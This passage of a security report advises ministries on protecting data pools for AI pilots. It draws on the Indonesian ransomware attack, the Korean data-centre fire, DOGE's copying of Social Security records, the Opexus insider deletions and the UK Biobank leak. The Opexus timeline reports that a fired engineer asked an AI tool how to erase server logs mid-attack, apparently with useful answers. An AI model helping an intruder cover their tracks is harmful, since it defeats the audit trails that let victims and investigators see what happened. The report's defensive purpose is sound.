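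Backups of a pilot's pooled data should be on by default, and turning them off should require signed approval from someone with authority. The contract should name one person responsible for backups. Otherwise, if the ministry assumes the technology firm is copying the data and the firm assumes the ministry will ask for a copy, the pilot could be left without a backup even if neither is careless.

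### How many bodies the attack hit

Published counts run from 160 to 282, mainly because they measure different things on different days. The Surabaya site had 282 users, which officials called tenants. On 27 June the minister said that the attack had disrupted 239 of them, while the other 43 kept only spare copies there and carried on working. His breakdown of the 239 by type of body adds up to 241, so even this count was approximate. On 26 June the deputy minister had split the 282 into 238 and 44, but described the 44 as bodies that had recovered because they had fairly good backups, according to da Costa (2024). The 43 and the 44 are probably the same group, described differently.

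The figure of 210 dates from 25 June, when the government was still finding out which bodies had lost which data. "More than 160" comes from a Straits Times report in July and has no published breakdown; it may count the bodies that were still without their data. Anyone comparing incidents should check whether a figure counts all tenants, those whose services stopped or those that lost records.

### Audits, prosecutions and the permanent centre

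On 1 July 2024 the coordinating security minister announced that backups were now compulsory for every tenant and that the Batam site would take over automatically if another site failed. General and statistical data would move to the cloud to reduce the amount held at the national centre (Setkab's *Gov't Ensures Normal Operations at Temporary National Data Center* (2024)). ITPro's *This is why you need backups* reports that the president ordered the state auditor, BPKP, to examine the centres' governance and finances. The director general in charge, Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, announced his resignation on 4 July, according to Tempo's *Kominfo's Aptika Director General Resigns After National Data Center Hack* (2024).

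In March 2025 prosecutors opened a corruption case over the centres' procurement. They suspected that graft had caused the attack, according to Isaac (2025), *Graft allegations in National Data Center linked to 2024 ransomware attack*. A year later the Jakarta corruption court sentenced Semuel to six years in prison and another former director, Bambang Dwi Anggono, to nine. It also jailed a procurement officer and two company managers. The judges found that officials had dropped requirements from the tender so that a company called Lintasarta could win without meeting the international standard first required. The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case* (2026) puts the loss to the state at 140.8 billion rupiah, based on the auditor's figures.

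The reports of the verdict mention no finding that the graft let the attackers in. The link is also indirect, because the rigged contracts went to Lintasarta, while companies of the Telkom group ran the Surabaya site. The two did work together in a joint operation, which gives some support to a connection. The court established that certificates and requirements can disappear from a tender for reasons unrelated to security. A pilot's security officer should compare the signed contract with the original specification, line by line, before any records arrive.

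The permanent centre was meant to open in 2024. By March 2025 the target had moved to April (Isaac (2025), in *Indonesia's national data center in Cikarang set to open by April 2025*). That date slipped too, and GovInsider's *Indonesia shifting to more collaborative data centre strategy* describes the building as still in security testing, with agencies still on the temporary sites. ANTARA's *Komdigi Ministry still testing feasibility of National Data Center 1* quotes the minister now responsible, Meutya Hafid, who formerly chaired the commission, as saying that the centre will open once it has passed its stress tests. Temporary platforms often stay in use past their planned end dates, and a pilot's data pool could too.

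### What carries over to a pilot

Indonesia's vice president remarked that, after centralisation, "once it was hacked, everyone was affected". A shared data pool has the same weakness, but a pilot pool is a copy, whereas Indonesian agencies kept their working records in the Surabaya data centre. If ransomware locks the home-care pool, the hospitals go on treating patients, and the ministry can export the data again.

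The ministry may not need to back up the raw pool, since a backup would only save the time needed to export the data again. It does need copies of whatever exists nowhere else: the cleaning and joining programs, the developers' code, the trained models, the logs, and the table that links codes to names, which should be stored separately. If researchers need to reproduce a result exactly later, the ministry must also keep the version of the data they used.

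In the pilot's last six months, forty municipalities use the scores to plan visits. From then on, an outage affects people who need care, so the ministry has to treat the scoring service as a public service with its own backup. Municipalities also need a way to carry on without it, such as last month's list on paper.

### Losing storage without an attacker

On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries of its emergency power supply. The fire destroyed 96 systems. Operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, and the government later raised its count of affected systems to 709.

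Most systems had copies elsewhere, but G-Drive, the online storage where civil servants kept their working documents, did not. About 125,000 officials used it, and the fire destroyed all 858 terabytes it held. The interior ministry said the drive was too large to back up outside the centre.

That explanation is doubtful, because a link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, can carry 858 terabytes in about eight days. After that, only changed files need copying. Cost is a likelier reason than size, and the storage system's design may have made copying awkward. Operators of a large AI pool may be tempted to reason the same way, since images, scans and model files soon reach hundreds of terabytes.

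Many of the measures that stop an intruder, such as strong passwords, would also have failed to protect data from the fire. A second copy in the next room would burn too, so a backup plan needs at least one copy in another building, far enough away that one fire or flood cannot reach both.

### Separating tenants and sign-ins

The ministry should give each developer its own workspace, with its own accounts, storage and network. An intruder who takes over the spin-off's workspace then has to break into the software company's separately. The tools that manage all the workspaces should be on a separate network, open only to a few administrators on dedicated computers, because whoever controls those tools can lock every workspace at once. The Surabaya intruders apparently gained similar control, since they disabled the storage that the virtual machines ran on.

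The link to the hospital system needs the most care. The hospital side should send files to the pool, and nothing in the pool should be able to open a connection back. The ministry can then delete the export account after each transfer and create a new one for the next.

Signing in with a password and a code from a phone is safer than using a password alone, but a fake sign-in page can collect both and pass them to the real site within seconds. A hardware security key prevents this. The server sends a random number, and the key signs it together with the address of the site the user is on, using a secret that never leaves the device. If the site is fake, the signed address is wrong and the real site rejects the sign-in.

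Security keys leave some gaps. A thief who infects a laptop can take over a session after the user has signed in, so administrators' sessions should be short. Programs that copy data at night can't use a key that a person has to press, and their stored passwords are a common weak point, so they need credentials that expire within hours. The help desk is another way in if it will replace a "lost" key for any caller who sounds convincing.

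Written policy is poor evidence that these protections exist. In the Jakarta case, the ministry listed strong passwords, a second sign-in factor and separated networks among the operator's measures. But part of that list concerned Flou, the replacement cloud that the ministry designated on 29 July, after the attack. Stratsea states that the original system had no second factor. A ministry judging a supplier should ask for a live demonstration that signing in with only a password fails.

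### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption protects stored records from anyone who obtains the disks without the key. Large systems usually encrypt the records with a data key, then encrypt that key with a master key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key on request without revealing it. To read the records, the platform sends the encrypted data key to the module, which decrypts it and sends it back.

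If the ministry owns the module, it can refuse requests and keep its own record of them. It can also make the technology firm's backups unreadable to the firm by withdrawing the master key, as long as nobody has kept an unlocked data key. If the firm holds the keys, the ministry has to rely on the firm's promise, and supplier-held keys are also one cause of lock-in.

Encryption does little to stop a dishonest developer or an intruder using an approved user's account. It also does not stop ransomware, which encrypts the already encrypted files again.

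Encryption keys also need to be stored separately from the data. In a 2021 circular, Indonesia's communications ministry told agencies to encrypt their data and to store both data and keys in their own data centre or in the national one. An agency that kept both in Surabaya would have lost them in the same attack. The home-care ministry should keep its master key away from the pool and a spare in another building, because it could not read its data if every copy were lost. It can split the spare among five officials so that rebuilding it takes any three of them.

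### Copies that an intruder cannot alter

Ransomware attackers look for backups because a victim with good copies has little reason to pay. InfoKomputer reports that in Surabaya the services for disk snapshots and for recovering machines from backup stopped along with the other services. If an administrator's account can delete a backup, an intruder who controls that account can delete it too.

The ministry can protect its backups in two usual ways. It can write copies to storage that blocks every change or deletion until a set date, no matter who requests it, or to tape or disks that staff then unplug. Locked storage is easier to run every night, while unplugged media also survive a flaw in the locking software but require someone to remember to move them. A pilot can afford to do both for the few terabytes it cannot recreate.

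Recent backups are not enough on their own. If the ministry keeps only seven nightly copies and an intruder quietly changed some incomes ten days ago, all seven copies contain the wrong incomes. Keeping a weekly copy for two months and a monthly copy for the length of the pilot gives staff older versions to compare with. They can also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if any part of the file does, and check it before they train on the data.

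Locked backups make it harder to delete data when a pilot ends. If the pilot closes in June and a backup stays locked until December, the ministry cannot keep its promise to delete the data in June. It should set the lock to expire by the closing date, or encrypt each backup with its own key and destroy that key when the pilot ends.

### How long a restore takes

A ministry with perfect backups can still be offline for weeks. Suppose the live service and its data come to 200 terabytes. That is 1.6 million gigabits:

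| Link speed | Time at full speed | Time at 60% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | about 44 hours | about 74 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | about 18.5 days | about 31 days |

Links seldom run at full speed for days, so the last column is closer to what a manager should expect. Slow disks, decryption and checks for hidden malware add more time. Before copying any files, staff also have to find out how the intruder got in and build clean machines, or they will restore the data into a system that is still compromised.

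Deciding beforehand which data to transfer first saves more time than a faster link. If the municipalities need only the model and current clients' details at first, and these total 200 gigabytes, even the slow link can transfer them in about half an hour. The historical records can follow over the next month.

The ministry can learn these times only by rehearsing a restore. It should restore to empty machines before real records arrive, and repeat the exercise at least once before the municipalities start relying on the scores. The staff who would be on duty should work from the written instructions, without the old system's passwords or address book. Rehearsals tend to reveal simple faults, such as a key that nobody can find or a backup job that has skipped one folder for months. In Indonesia, the 44 bodies with usable copies recovered within a week, while most of the other 238 were still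 waiting when the attackers released the decryption key for free.

### Shielding data while a computer uses it

Stored records can stay encrypted, and so can records in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to calculate anything. During that time they lie readable in the computer's memory, where the technology firm's administrators could copy them. Confidential computing narrows this gap with special hardware:

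1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The machine's operator can start or stop the protected area but sees only scrambled contents.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. This is called attestation.
3. The ministry's key server compares the fingerprint with the version its staff have approved. It releases the data key only if they match.

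In the home-care programme, the firm could then rent out the computers without letting its ordinary administrators read pensioners' records. The method does not stop an approved developer from misusing access or protect against a flaw in the approved software. It also cannot guarantee that the service keeps running, since the firm can still switch the computers off.

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three need physical access. The researchers put an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory to watch or redirect the encrypted traffic. To keep computers fast, the chips' memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text each time, which reveals patterns. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered signing keys used for attestation, which an attacker could use to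 make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

Intel and AMD, which make the chips, responded that they do not design their confidential computing features to withstand someone who can tamper with the hardware. This matters because a ministry may want to guard against the supplier that owns the building. Confidential computing still protects well against a hacker who breaks in over the network or an administrator working remotely, but it only makes an attack by the supplier harder and cannot guarantee to prevent one. A ministry can lower the risk by accepting attestation only from specific chips whose location it knows, kept in locked cabinets that its own staff inspect. For the most sensitive defence records, it may be simpler for the ministry to run the machines itself.

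### Attackers with AI tools

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers combine automated tools with cheap open models, or buy illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). It said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026).

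Neither agency's warning singles out data pools for AI pilots, but the change matters to these pools because pilots have long relied on obscurity for protection. A small test system with a forgotten export account used to be safe for a while because skilled intruders had better uses for their time. When an attack takes almost no effort, somebody will probably try it.

The ministry therefore has more attempted attacks to repel and less time to react. In the Surabaya attack, about two days passed between the intruders' first known move and the encryption, and an automated attack could take much less time. Alarms should cut off a suspicious account at once and let a person restore it, even though this will sometimes lock out an innocent developer. The pilot should install software fixes within days on anything reachable from the internet. If it cannot, it should put the system behind a private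 connection that only registered devices can reach.

### Records that must stay secret for decades

Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are encryption and signature methods designed to resist future quantum computers. The US standards body published the first of these in 2024, and both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms in use today, according to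 The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Even when encryption faces no immediate threat, an attacker can record encrypted traffic or steal an encrypted backup today and decrypt it once a method becomes available. This matters more for a health ministry than for an online shop, because a diagnosis can stay sensitive for life, and an inherited disease also reveals something about the patient's children.

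In a test proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, *x* is the number of years the records must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the old encryption, and *z* is the number of years until somebody can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some records will become readable while they still matter. For example, a 20-year-old soldier's service file may need protection for 60 years. If the ministry needs two years to switch, the old encryption would have to hold for 62 years. Nobody could promise that even before December, and the new findings make *z* smaller or at least less certain.

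Replacing the encryption later does not protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. A pilot that has not yet exported its data can choose how to protect the transfer first. It should require post-quantum key exchange on every connection that carries records, including developers' remote sessions, which display real records. For the initial bulk transfer, staff can carry encrypted disks between buildings and deliver the key separately. The records then never cross a network that an outsider could tap, so this works whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

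Staff should inventory where existing pools use encryption and which algorithms they use. They should deal with old backups first, re-encrypting them under the new standards or destroying any that nobody needs. The inventory should include digital signatures, because attestation and software updates depend on them, and an attacker who could forge a signature would not need to decrypt anything.

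## Limiting what administrators and contractors can do

Access controls and encryption keep outsiders out of a data pool, but administrators run those systems. They also install software fixes, make backups and create accounts, which requires more access than any developer has. An administrator in the home-care programme can copy or delete the whole pool, change a pensioner's recorded income, or create an account under an invented name. Many administrators can also edit the logs, so the ministry may never find out about the misuse.

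In security, an insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it or lets others use it. In the home-care programme, insiders could include ministry staff, the technology firm's engineers and any subcontractors. Two recent American cases show what insiders can do. Neither was an AI pilot, but both involved a bulk copy of official records and contractors with administrator rights, as every pilot does.

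### The copy of the Social Security file

The US Social Security Administration's master file, NUMIDENT, holds the information people gave when they applied for a Social Security card. It lists the Social Security numbers, names, dates and places of birth, citizenship, race and ethnicity, and parents' names of more than 300 million people. Americans use their Social Security numbers to identify themselves to banks and employers, so the file would be very useful to a thief.

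In August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint about a copy of NUMIDENT, the agency's database of Social Security numbers. The complaint concerned agency staff who had come from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation founded by Elon Musk. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* (2025) sets out the sequence. On 10 June, days after the Supreme Court lifted an order restricting DOGE's access, a former DOGE employee asked for a copy of NUMIDENT in a private area of the agency's Amazon cloud. On 16 June career security staff wrote in a risk assessment that unauthorised access would have a "catastrophic impact", and recommended against using real data. Another DOGE-affiliated official approved the request, and the copy was apparently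 transferred in late June. In July the chief information officer, who had also come from DOGE, authorised work on it. He wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and that "I accept all risks associated with this implementation and operation".

The agency does not deny that the copy exists, but disputes that it was in danger. Borges's lawyer said that the private area lacked independent security, monitoring and oversight. The agency replied that the area was long established and isolated from the internet, that senior career officials administered it with oversight from the security team, and that the agency knew of no compromise. Both descriptions could be accurate, because isolation from the internet does little to restrain people who already have accounts inside the area, and Borges was worried about those people.

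In January 2026 the government had to correct part of its account. A group of unions and an advocacy organisation had sued to keep DOGE out of the data, and on 16 January Justice Department lawyers told the court what the agency had since discovered. The Office of Rep. John B. Larson's *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026), a news report on the congressman's website, describes the filing. The government now admits four things:

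- DOGE members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved. The agency cannot establish what they shared or whether it is still there.
- In March 2025 a DOGE staffer emailed colleagues an encrypted file that seems to describe about 1,000 people. The agency has not managed to open it.
- DOGE staff could still reach personal data while a court order barred them from it.
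- A DOGE employee made an agreement with a political advocacy group to share Social Security data, with the aim of overturning election results in some states. The agency learned of this in November 2025 and had not yet seen evidence that any data went to the group.

The agency referred two employees to a federal watchdog for possible breaches of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by civil servants. A Justice Department official said at the time that the department was not investigating DOGE.

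The filing confirms Borges's report that Cloudflare was used, but it does not refer to his complaint, and the admissions leave open whether the NUMIDENT copy had weaker protection than the agency's rules require. His lawyer therefore went too far in saying that the government had now admitted what Borges had been saying all along.

A more serious claim followed in March 2026 and remains an allegation. Fowler, Joffe-Block and Bond (2026), in *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data*, report that an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE software engineer claimed to have kept copies of NUMIDENT and the agency's file of deaths, at least one of them supposedly on a personal thumb drive. The engineer also allegedly claimed to have kept "God-level" access to the agency's systems, and allegedly wanted to share the data with a private employer.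 The agency said that everyone named had strongly refuted this, and The Washington Post, which broke the story, had been unable to verify it. On 6 March, the agency's inspector general told Congress that the office was reviewing an anonymous complaint about misuse of data by a former DOGE employee, but declined to say more to avoid deterring future complainants.

If the agency had kept complete records of who copied what, it could probably have settled the thumb-drive question in an afternoon.

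### Ninety-six databases in an hour

Opexus, a software company in Washington, supplies more than 45 federal agencies with systems for handling audits, investigations and freedom-of-information requests, and stores the data for some of them. It hired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers in October 2023 and March 2024 respectively.

Both brothers had been to prison for hacking. They pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, among other crimes, and Sohaib had used a contractor's job at the State Department to take passport and visa records. The U.S. Department of Justice announced their sentences in *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*, and anyone could have found them by searching for the brothers' names. CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* reports the company's explanation that its background checks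 covered only seven years.

The convictions came out because a customer looked. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, required its own check before Sohaib could work with its inspector general. Its officials found the criminal records and warned Opexus's security chief, according to Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025). Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what happened next:

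| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib fails to log in; Muneeb finds that his own account still works |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of one agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the database server's logs |
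| 5:44 p.m. | He asks the tool how to clear the Windows server's logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions stop, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | He copies 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his work laptop to a USB drive |

The databases were deleted at a rate of one every 35 seconds. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated for the company's side, had earlier counted only a little over 30 deletions, and Bloomberg reported that they began while the meeting was still going on. Prosecutors also accused Muneeb of stealing tax information on at least 450 people. Three days after the dismissal, somebody wiped both work laptops by reinstalling their operating systems.

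The brothers had been misusing their access before they were dismissed. On 1 February Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's public website, which Opexus maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and it was then used to get into the complainant's email. According to the indictment, Muneeb took about 5,400 user names and passwords in this and similar ways and got into hundreds of email accounts.

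Some of the data was never recovered. Agencies told people who had filed information requests between 14 and 18 February that their requests had been lost, which suggests that the last usable backup was about four days old. At the Export-Import Bank, the gap was a month. Opexus told customers that it had no evidence of the brothers taking sensitive information, but Mandiant's report recorded the 1,805 files. A ministry's contract should give it the raw logs directly, so that it does not depend on its supplier's first account of an incident.

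Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts the same day, then changed his mind partway through the judge's questions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) still allowed prosecutors to show the jury an edited version of the statement, because he had agreed to that in writing. A week later, the jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without naming the brother it concerns.

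### Vetting the people who run the machines

A background check that went back nine years would have kept both brothers out of Opexus. The company has since extended its checks to ten years, but this is a weak safeguard. The brothers pleaded guilty in June 2015, so if the ten years are counted from conviction to the day of the check, a check made this month would miss their convictions again. Searching the internet for an applicant's name is free and has no cut-off date, though employment law in many countries restricts how an employer may use the results.

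The timing of a background check matters as much as its depth. Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that security clearances would follow, that they never did, and that the company kept moving him from task to task. He has reason to shift the blame, but the FDIC's check did come about a year into the job, after he had worked on systems full of government records. In a pilot, nobody should get an administrator account before their check is complete, including the supplier's engineers and subcontractors. The home-care ministry should keep the right to run its own checks on them, since the FDIC's own check was the one that worked.

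Vetting can identify people with a history of problems, but not an administrator with a clean record who gets into debt or develops a grudge during the pilot. It also offers little protection against officials whom the government itself has appointed, as in the Social Security case.

### Rights for one task and a short time

Muneeb could delete the databases of many agencies from a single account. Engineers rarely need that much access. Suppose an administrator has permanent rights over 96 databases. In a 168-hour week, that is 16,128 database-hours during which a bad decision or a stolen password could do damage. If the administrator does five jobs a week, each taking two hours on one database, the work requires only ten database-hours of access.

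Systems that grant temporary rights work roughly like this:

1. The administrator files a request that names the task, the database and the time needed.
2. The system, or a colleague for riskier jobs, checks the request against a list of planned work.
3. The administrator's account gains the rights for that database only.
4. The rights lapse when the time runs out, whether or not the administrator remembers to give them up.

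On 18 February, such a system would have given Muneeb access to, at most, the one database he was working on. It might also have stopped the password lookup on 1 February, because Sohaib would have had to invent a task that required it. A better remedy for that particular theft is for websites to store only a scrambled version of each password, which lets them check the password without being able to reveal it.

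Granting rights only on request causes delays, which engineers resent most during a night-time outage. Most organisations therefore keep an emergency account with full rights, a sealed password and an alarm that goes off whenever someone uses it. The program that grants the rights also becomes a very valuable target for attackers, so the people who run it should not be the ones who request access through it.

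### A second person for copies and deletions

Under a two-person rule, the platform holds a risky command until a second person approves it. Deleting a whole database is a good candidate for the rule, since a pilot will seldom need to do it more than a few times a month. The rule would have held Muneeb's first deletion, at 4:56 p.m., and the 95 that followed.

The person who approves a command must be independent of the person who issues it. Opexus employed twins, Muneeb and Sohaib, and on 1 February each knew what the other was doing. If any engineer could have approved any other's command, Sohaib could have approved Muneeb's. In the home-care programme, the firm's engineers could propose a deletion and a ministry employee could approve it. The NUMIDENT copy had no such independent check, because one DOGE official requested it, another signed it off and a third authorised it.

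Copying is harder to control than deletion because administrators routinely move data for legitimate reasons. The usual safeguard is a limit on the size of each copy, but an insider can get around it by making many smaller copies. If the limit is 10,000 rows at a time, an administrator who copies 9,000 a day would have the records of all 700,000 pensioners in 78 days. A second limit of 20,000 rows a week would stop them on the third day. Restrictions on copying and deletion also have to cover the systems the database runs on. An engineer who can't run the delete command may still be able to delete the database's virtual machine, or copy its disk and read the data if the ministry doesn't hold the encryption keys.

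None of this would have protected the 1,805 files, because they were already on Muneeb's laptop when he plugged in the drive. To prevent that, the ministry needs administrators to work through remote sessions that leave nothing on their own machines, and it needs laptops that block USB storage.

An approver who sees forty requests a day will start approving them without checking by the second week, so it is better to require a second person's approval for three or four kinds of command than for every command. A ministry can also delay permanent deletion, so that a deleted database disappears from view at once but stays recoverable for a fortnight. This delay would have saved most of the data the agencies lost, even without backups that administrators cannot alter or delete.

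### Ending access before the meeting starts

Opexus closed Sohaib's account at 4:50 p.m. but missed Muneeb's, and that oversight led to nearly everything in the table. The company has since said that it did not handle the dismissals properly and has retrained its personnel staff.

A departure procedure depends mostly on doing things in the right order. Personnel staff tell the security team before they tell the employee. The security team then uses a list made in advance to shut off everything the person can reach, including remote connections, database accounts, cloud keys and any open sessions, since closing an account does not always end a session in progress. A second person checks that the accounts no longer work before the meeting with the employee begins. If the employee works from home, the team should also lock the laptop remotely, because the Akhter brothers kept their laptops long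 enough for somebody to wipe them.

Shared passwords need special care. In an email to dozens of federal employees after the dismissal, Sohaib claimed that everyone at Opexus used the same user name and password for the databases. Bloomberg reported that the FBI was looking into it. If he was right, the company would have had to change that password as well as close his and his brother's personal accounts.

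Customers also need advance notice of a dismissal. On 20 February Muneeb tried at least three times to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop, and four days later he drove to Texas with a government identity card that Opexus could not cancel. The contract should require the technology firm to tell the ministry before dismissing an engineer who works on the home-care pool, so that the ministry can withdraw the passes it issued at the moment of dismissal.

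The procedure for removing access should not wait for a dismissal. Once the FDIC had raised the alarm, Opexus had reason to suspend both brothers' access rights while it decided what to do, putting them on paid leave if necessary. This would have been a little unfair to them if they had been innocent.

### Logs that administrators cannot reach

Two of Muneeb's questions to the AI tool were about erasing logs. Prosecutors wrote that the brothers turned to the tool when they did not know the commands they needed, so a lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Investigators still reconstructed the hour, with some luck. According to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026), a video-meeting recording was still running. That is probably how prosecutors could quote Sohaib saying at 5:14 p.m. that the authorities would probably raid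 the place.

A ministry should give the pool's administrators no account on the separate server that collects the logs. It can also chain the log entries, so that each includes a fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody alters an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. An administrator could recalculate the whole chain, so the server should send the newest fingerprint every few minutes to an outside body, such as the tax office or the data protection authority, which only has to keep it.

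Logs do not prevent deletions, but people or software can monitor them. If the platform had suspended any account that deleted five databases in ten minutes, Muneeb would have lost his access at about 4:59 p.m., with about 91 databases still intact.

In the Social Security case, the agency had no usable record of what went to Cloudflare because the data left by a route it did not know about. A ministry can prevent this by having the pool's network refuse every outgoing connection except to addresses on a short approved list, and log the attempts it refuses. The ministry's own equipment then records every transfer.

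### An officer who can refuse

Career security staff at the Social Security Administration assessed the copy, called the risk very high and recommended against using real data. They had no power to stop it, and the chief information officer accepted the risk.

Under EU data protection law, a public body must appoint a data protection officer and may not punish the officer for doing the job, but the officer only advises and monitors. The home-care ministry could go further and require an officer's approval for every copy of the pool. The platform also needs to enforce this rule technically. If it releases the key to the records only when the officer and a second official both approve, an unapproved copy will be unreadable.

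A veto without appeal gives one unelected official control over policy that a minister answers for. Somebody has to be able to accept a risk, or nothing would get built. A cautious officer could also block a useful pilot by never making a decision. A deadline for decisions and a named person to hear appeals would solve most of these problems. That person should have no stake in the project. At Social Security, the official who weighed the need against the risk came from the same group as the people who wanted the copy.

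### When the instruction comes from the top

All these controls depend on the agency wanting them to work. A minister or agency head can usually replace the officer, appoint a friendlier second approver, shorten the list of commands that need approval or tell the security team to create an account. These actions need not look like a breach. The NUMIDENT copy had a request, a risk assessment, a signature and an authorisation, so an auditor who checked only whether the required steps had been completed would have found that most had.

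Dividing control between public bodies helps more, up to a point. If the tax office holds part of the key to the home-care pool, the health minister cannot open it alone. But a head of government can order both to cooperate, and Michigan Public reports that the Trump administration was trying to bring together personal data from many federal and state agencies. Courts are more independent of the head of government, yet DOGE staff had access to Social Security data while a judge's order barred them from it, and the court learned of this only months later. An order to stop access should name the person who will close the accounts and require access logs as proof that access has ended.

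A ministry can set rules in advance that make an override slow and public. The rules can require anyone who overrules the officer to do so in writing, explain why invented or reduced data would not work, and send a copy to the data protection authority and the auditors before the data moves. A determined minister can change those rules, but doing so takes time and leaves a trace. Only records that staff never put in the pool are beyond the reach of an override, and even those remain in the original databases.

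Most of what the public knows about the Social Security case came from outside the chain of command, through Borges's complaint and a lawsuit that forced government lawyers to correct earlier statements to the court. Borges has since left the agency, which his lawyer says violated his rights. Staff on a pilot should be able to report an improper copy of the data to someone outside the ministry, and they should know that person's name before the first export.

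## Letting outside developers work without taking the data away

The developers on the home-care programme have to read pensioners' records, so the ministry can only decide where they read them and what they may take away. How firmly it can enforce those decisions depends on who runs the workspace.

### Who runs the workspace

If the ministry runs the workspace where developers use the data, its own staff open and close accounts, hold the logs and check what goes out. But the ministry then has to find engineers, a help desk and enough computing power, and an outage stops all three developers at once. The developers must also bring their code to somebody else's computers, which in this programme belong to a competitor, and do without some of their usual tools.

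If each developer runs its own workspace, the work will probably start sooner and go faster, but the ministry loses most of its control. Three copies of the pool now exist, under administrators the ministry has not vetted, and the ministry sees the logs only if the developers send them. The EU's sandbox rules allow this arrangement, and Article 59 of the AI Act almost seems written with it in mind.

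As a compromise, the developer can supply the computers while the ministry keeps the master encryption key, receives the logs in real time and operates the airlock. This protects well against carelessness but less well against a dishonest developer, who could copy the decrypted records. For a table that joins hospital and tax records, the ministry should run the workspace itself. For a heavily reduced table, the risk may not justify paying for the extra staff this requires.

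### How UK Biobank's records reached an online marketplace

UK Biobank, a research database on half a million volunteers, has tried both arrangements. The leak shows how records can leave a workspace that was supposed to keep them in, though it was not part of a government AI pilot. A charity runs the database, and the volunteers had agreed to share their data.

When the charity UK Biobank opened its data to researchers in 2012, they downloaded de-identified records and signed a contract promising to delete them when their project ended. In 2021 it added an online platform because whole genomes were too large to download. DNAnexus developed the platform on Amazon's cloud, according to UK Biobank's tender notice *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform*. In mid-2024 the platform became compulsory for nearly all new work, and staff marked the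 original files on it as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their own results, which journals require for publication. The rules forbade them to pass off participants' records as results, but nobody checked the files they downloaded.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed the charity that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, the Alibaba group's marketplace for private sellers. An Oversight Committee investigated, and its report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June, describes more than 160 suspicious listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anybody could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual people:

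- One advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller's screenshots led them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. A postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials and exported the data.
- Another showed a screenshot with participant codes from a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital ran with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher obtained the dataset on offer, which turned out to match a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how codes from one project came to advertise data from another.
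- The last led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee, also unregistered, had used a registered researcher's account.

The charity believes that in each case someone modified a table of participants' records inside the platform and then exported it. A later tip-off concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. Staff could not link the company's sample dataset to any project, but a screenshot in its teaching materials led them to Soochow University.

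Staff could trace where the tables came from using a few rows, apparently because the codes that stand in for names differ from project to project. A ministry can copy this cheap safeguard by giving each developer different codes for the same pensioners, which also stops two developers from joining their tables.

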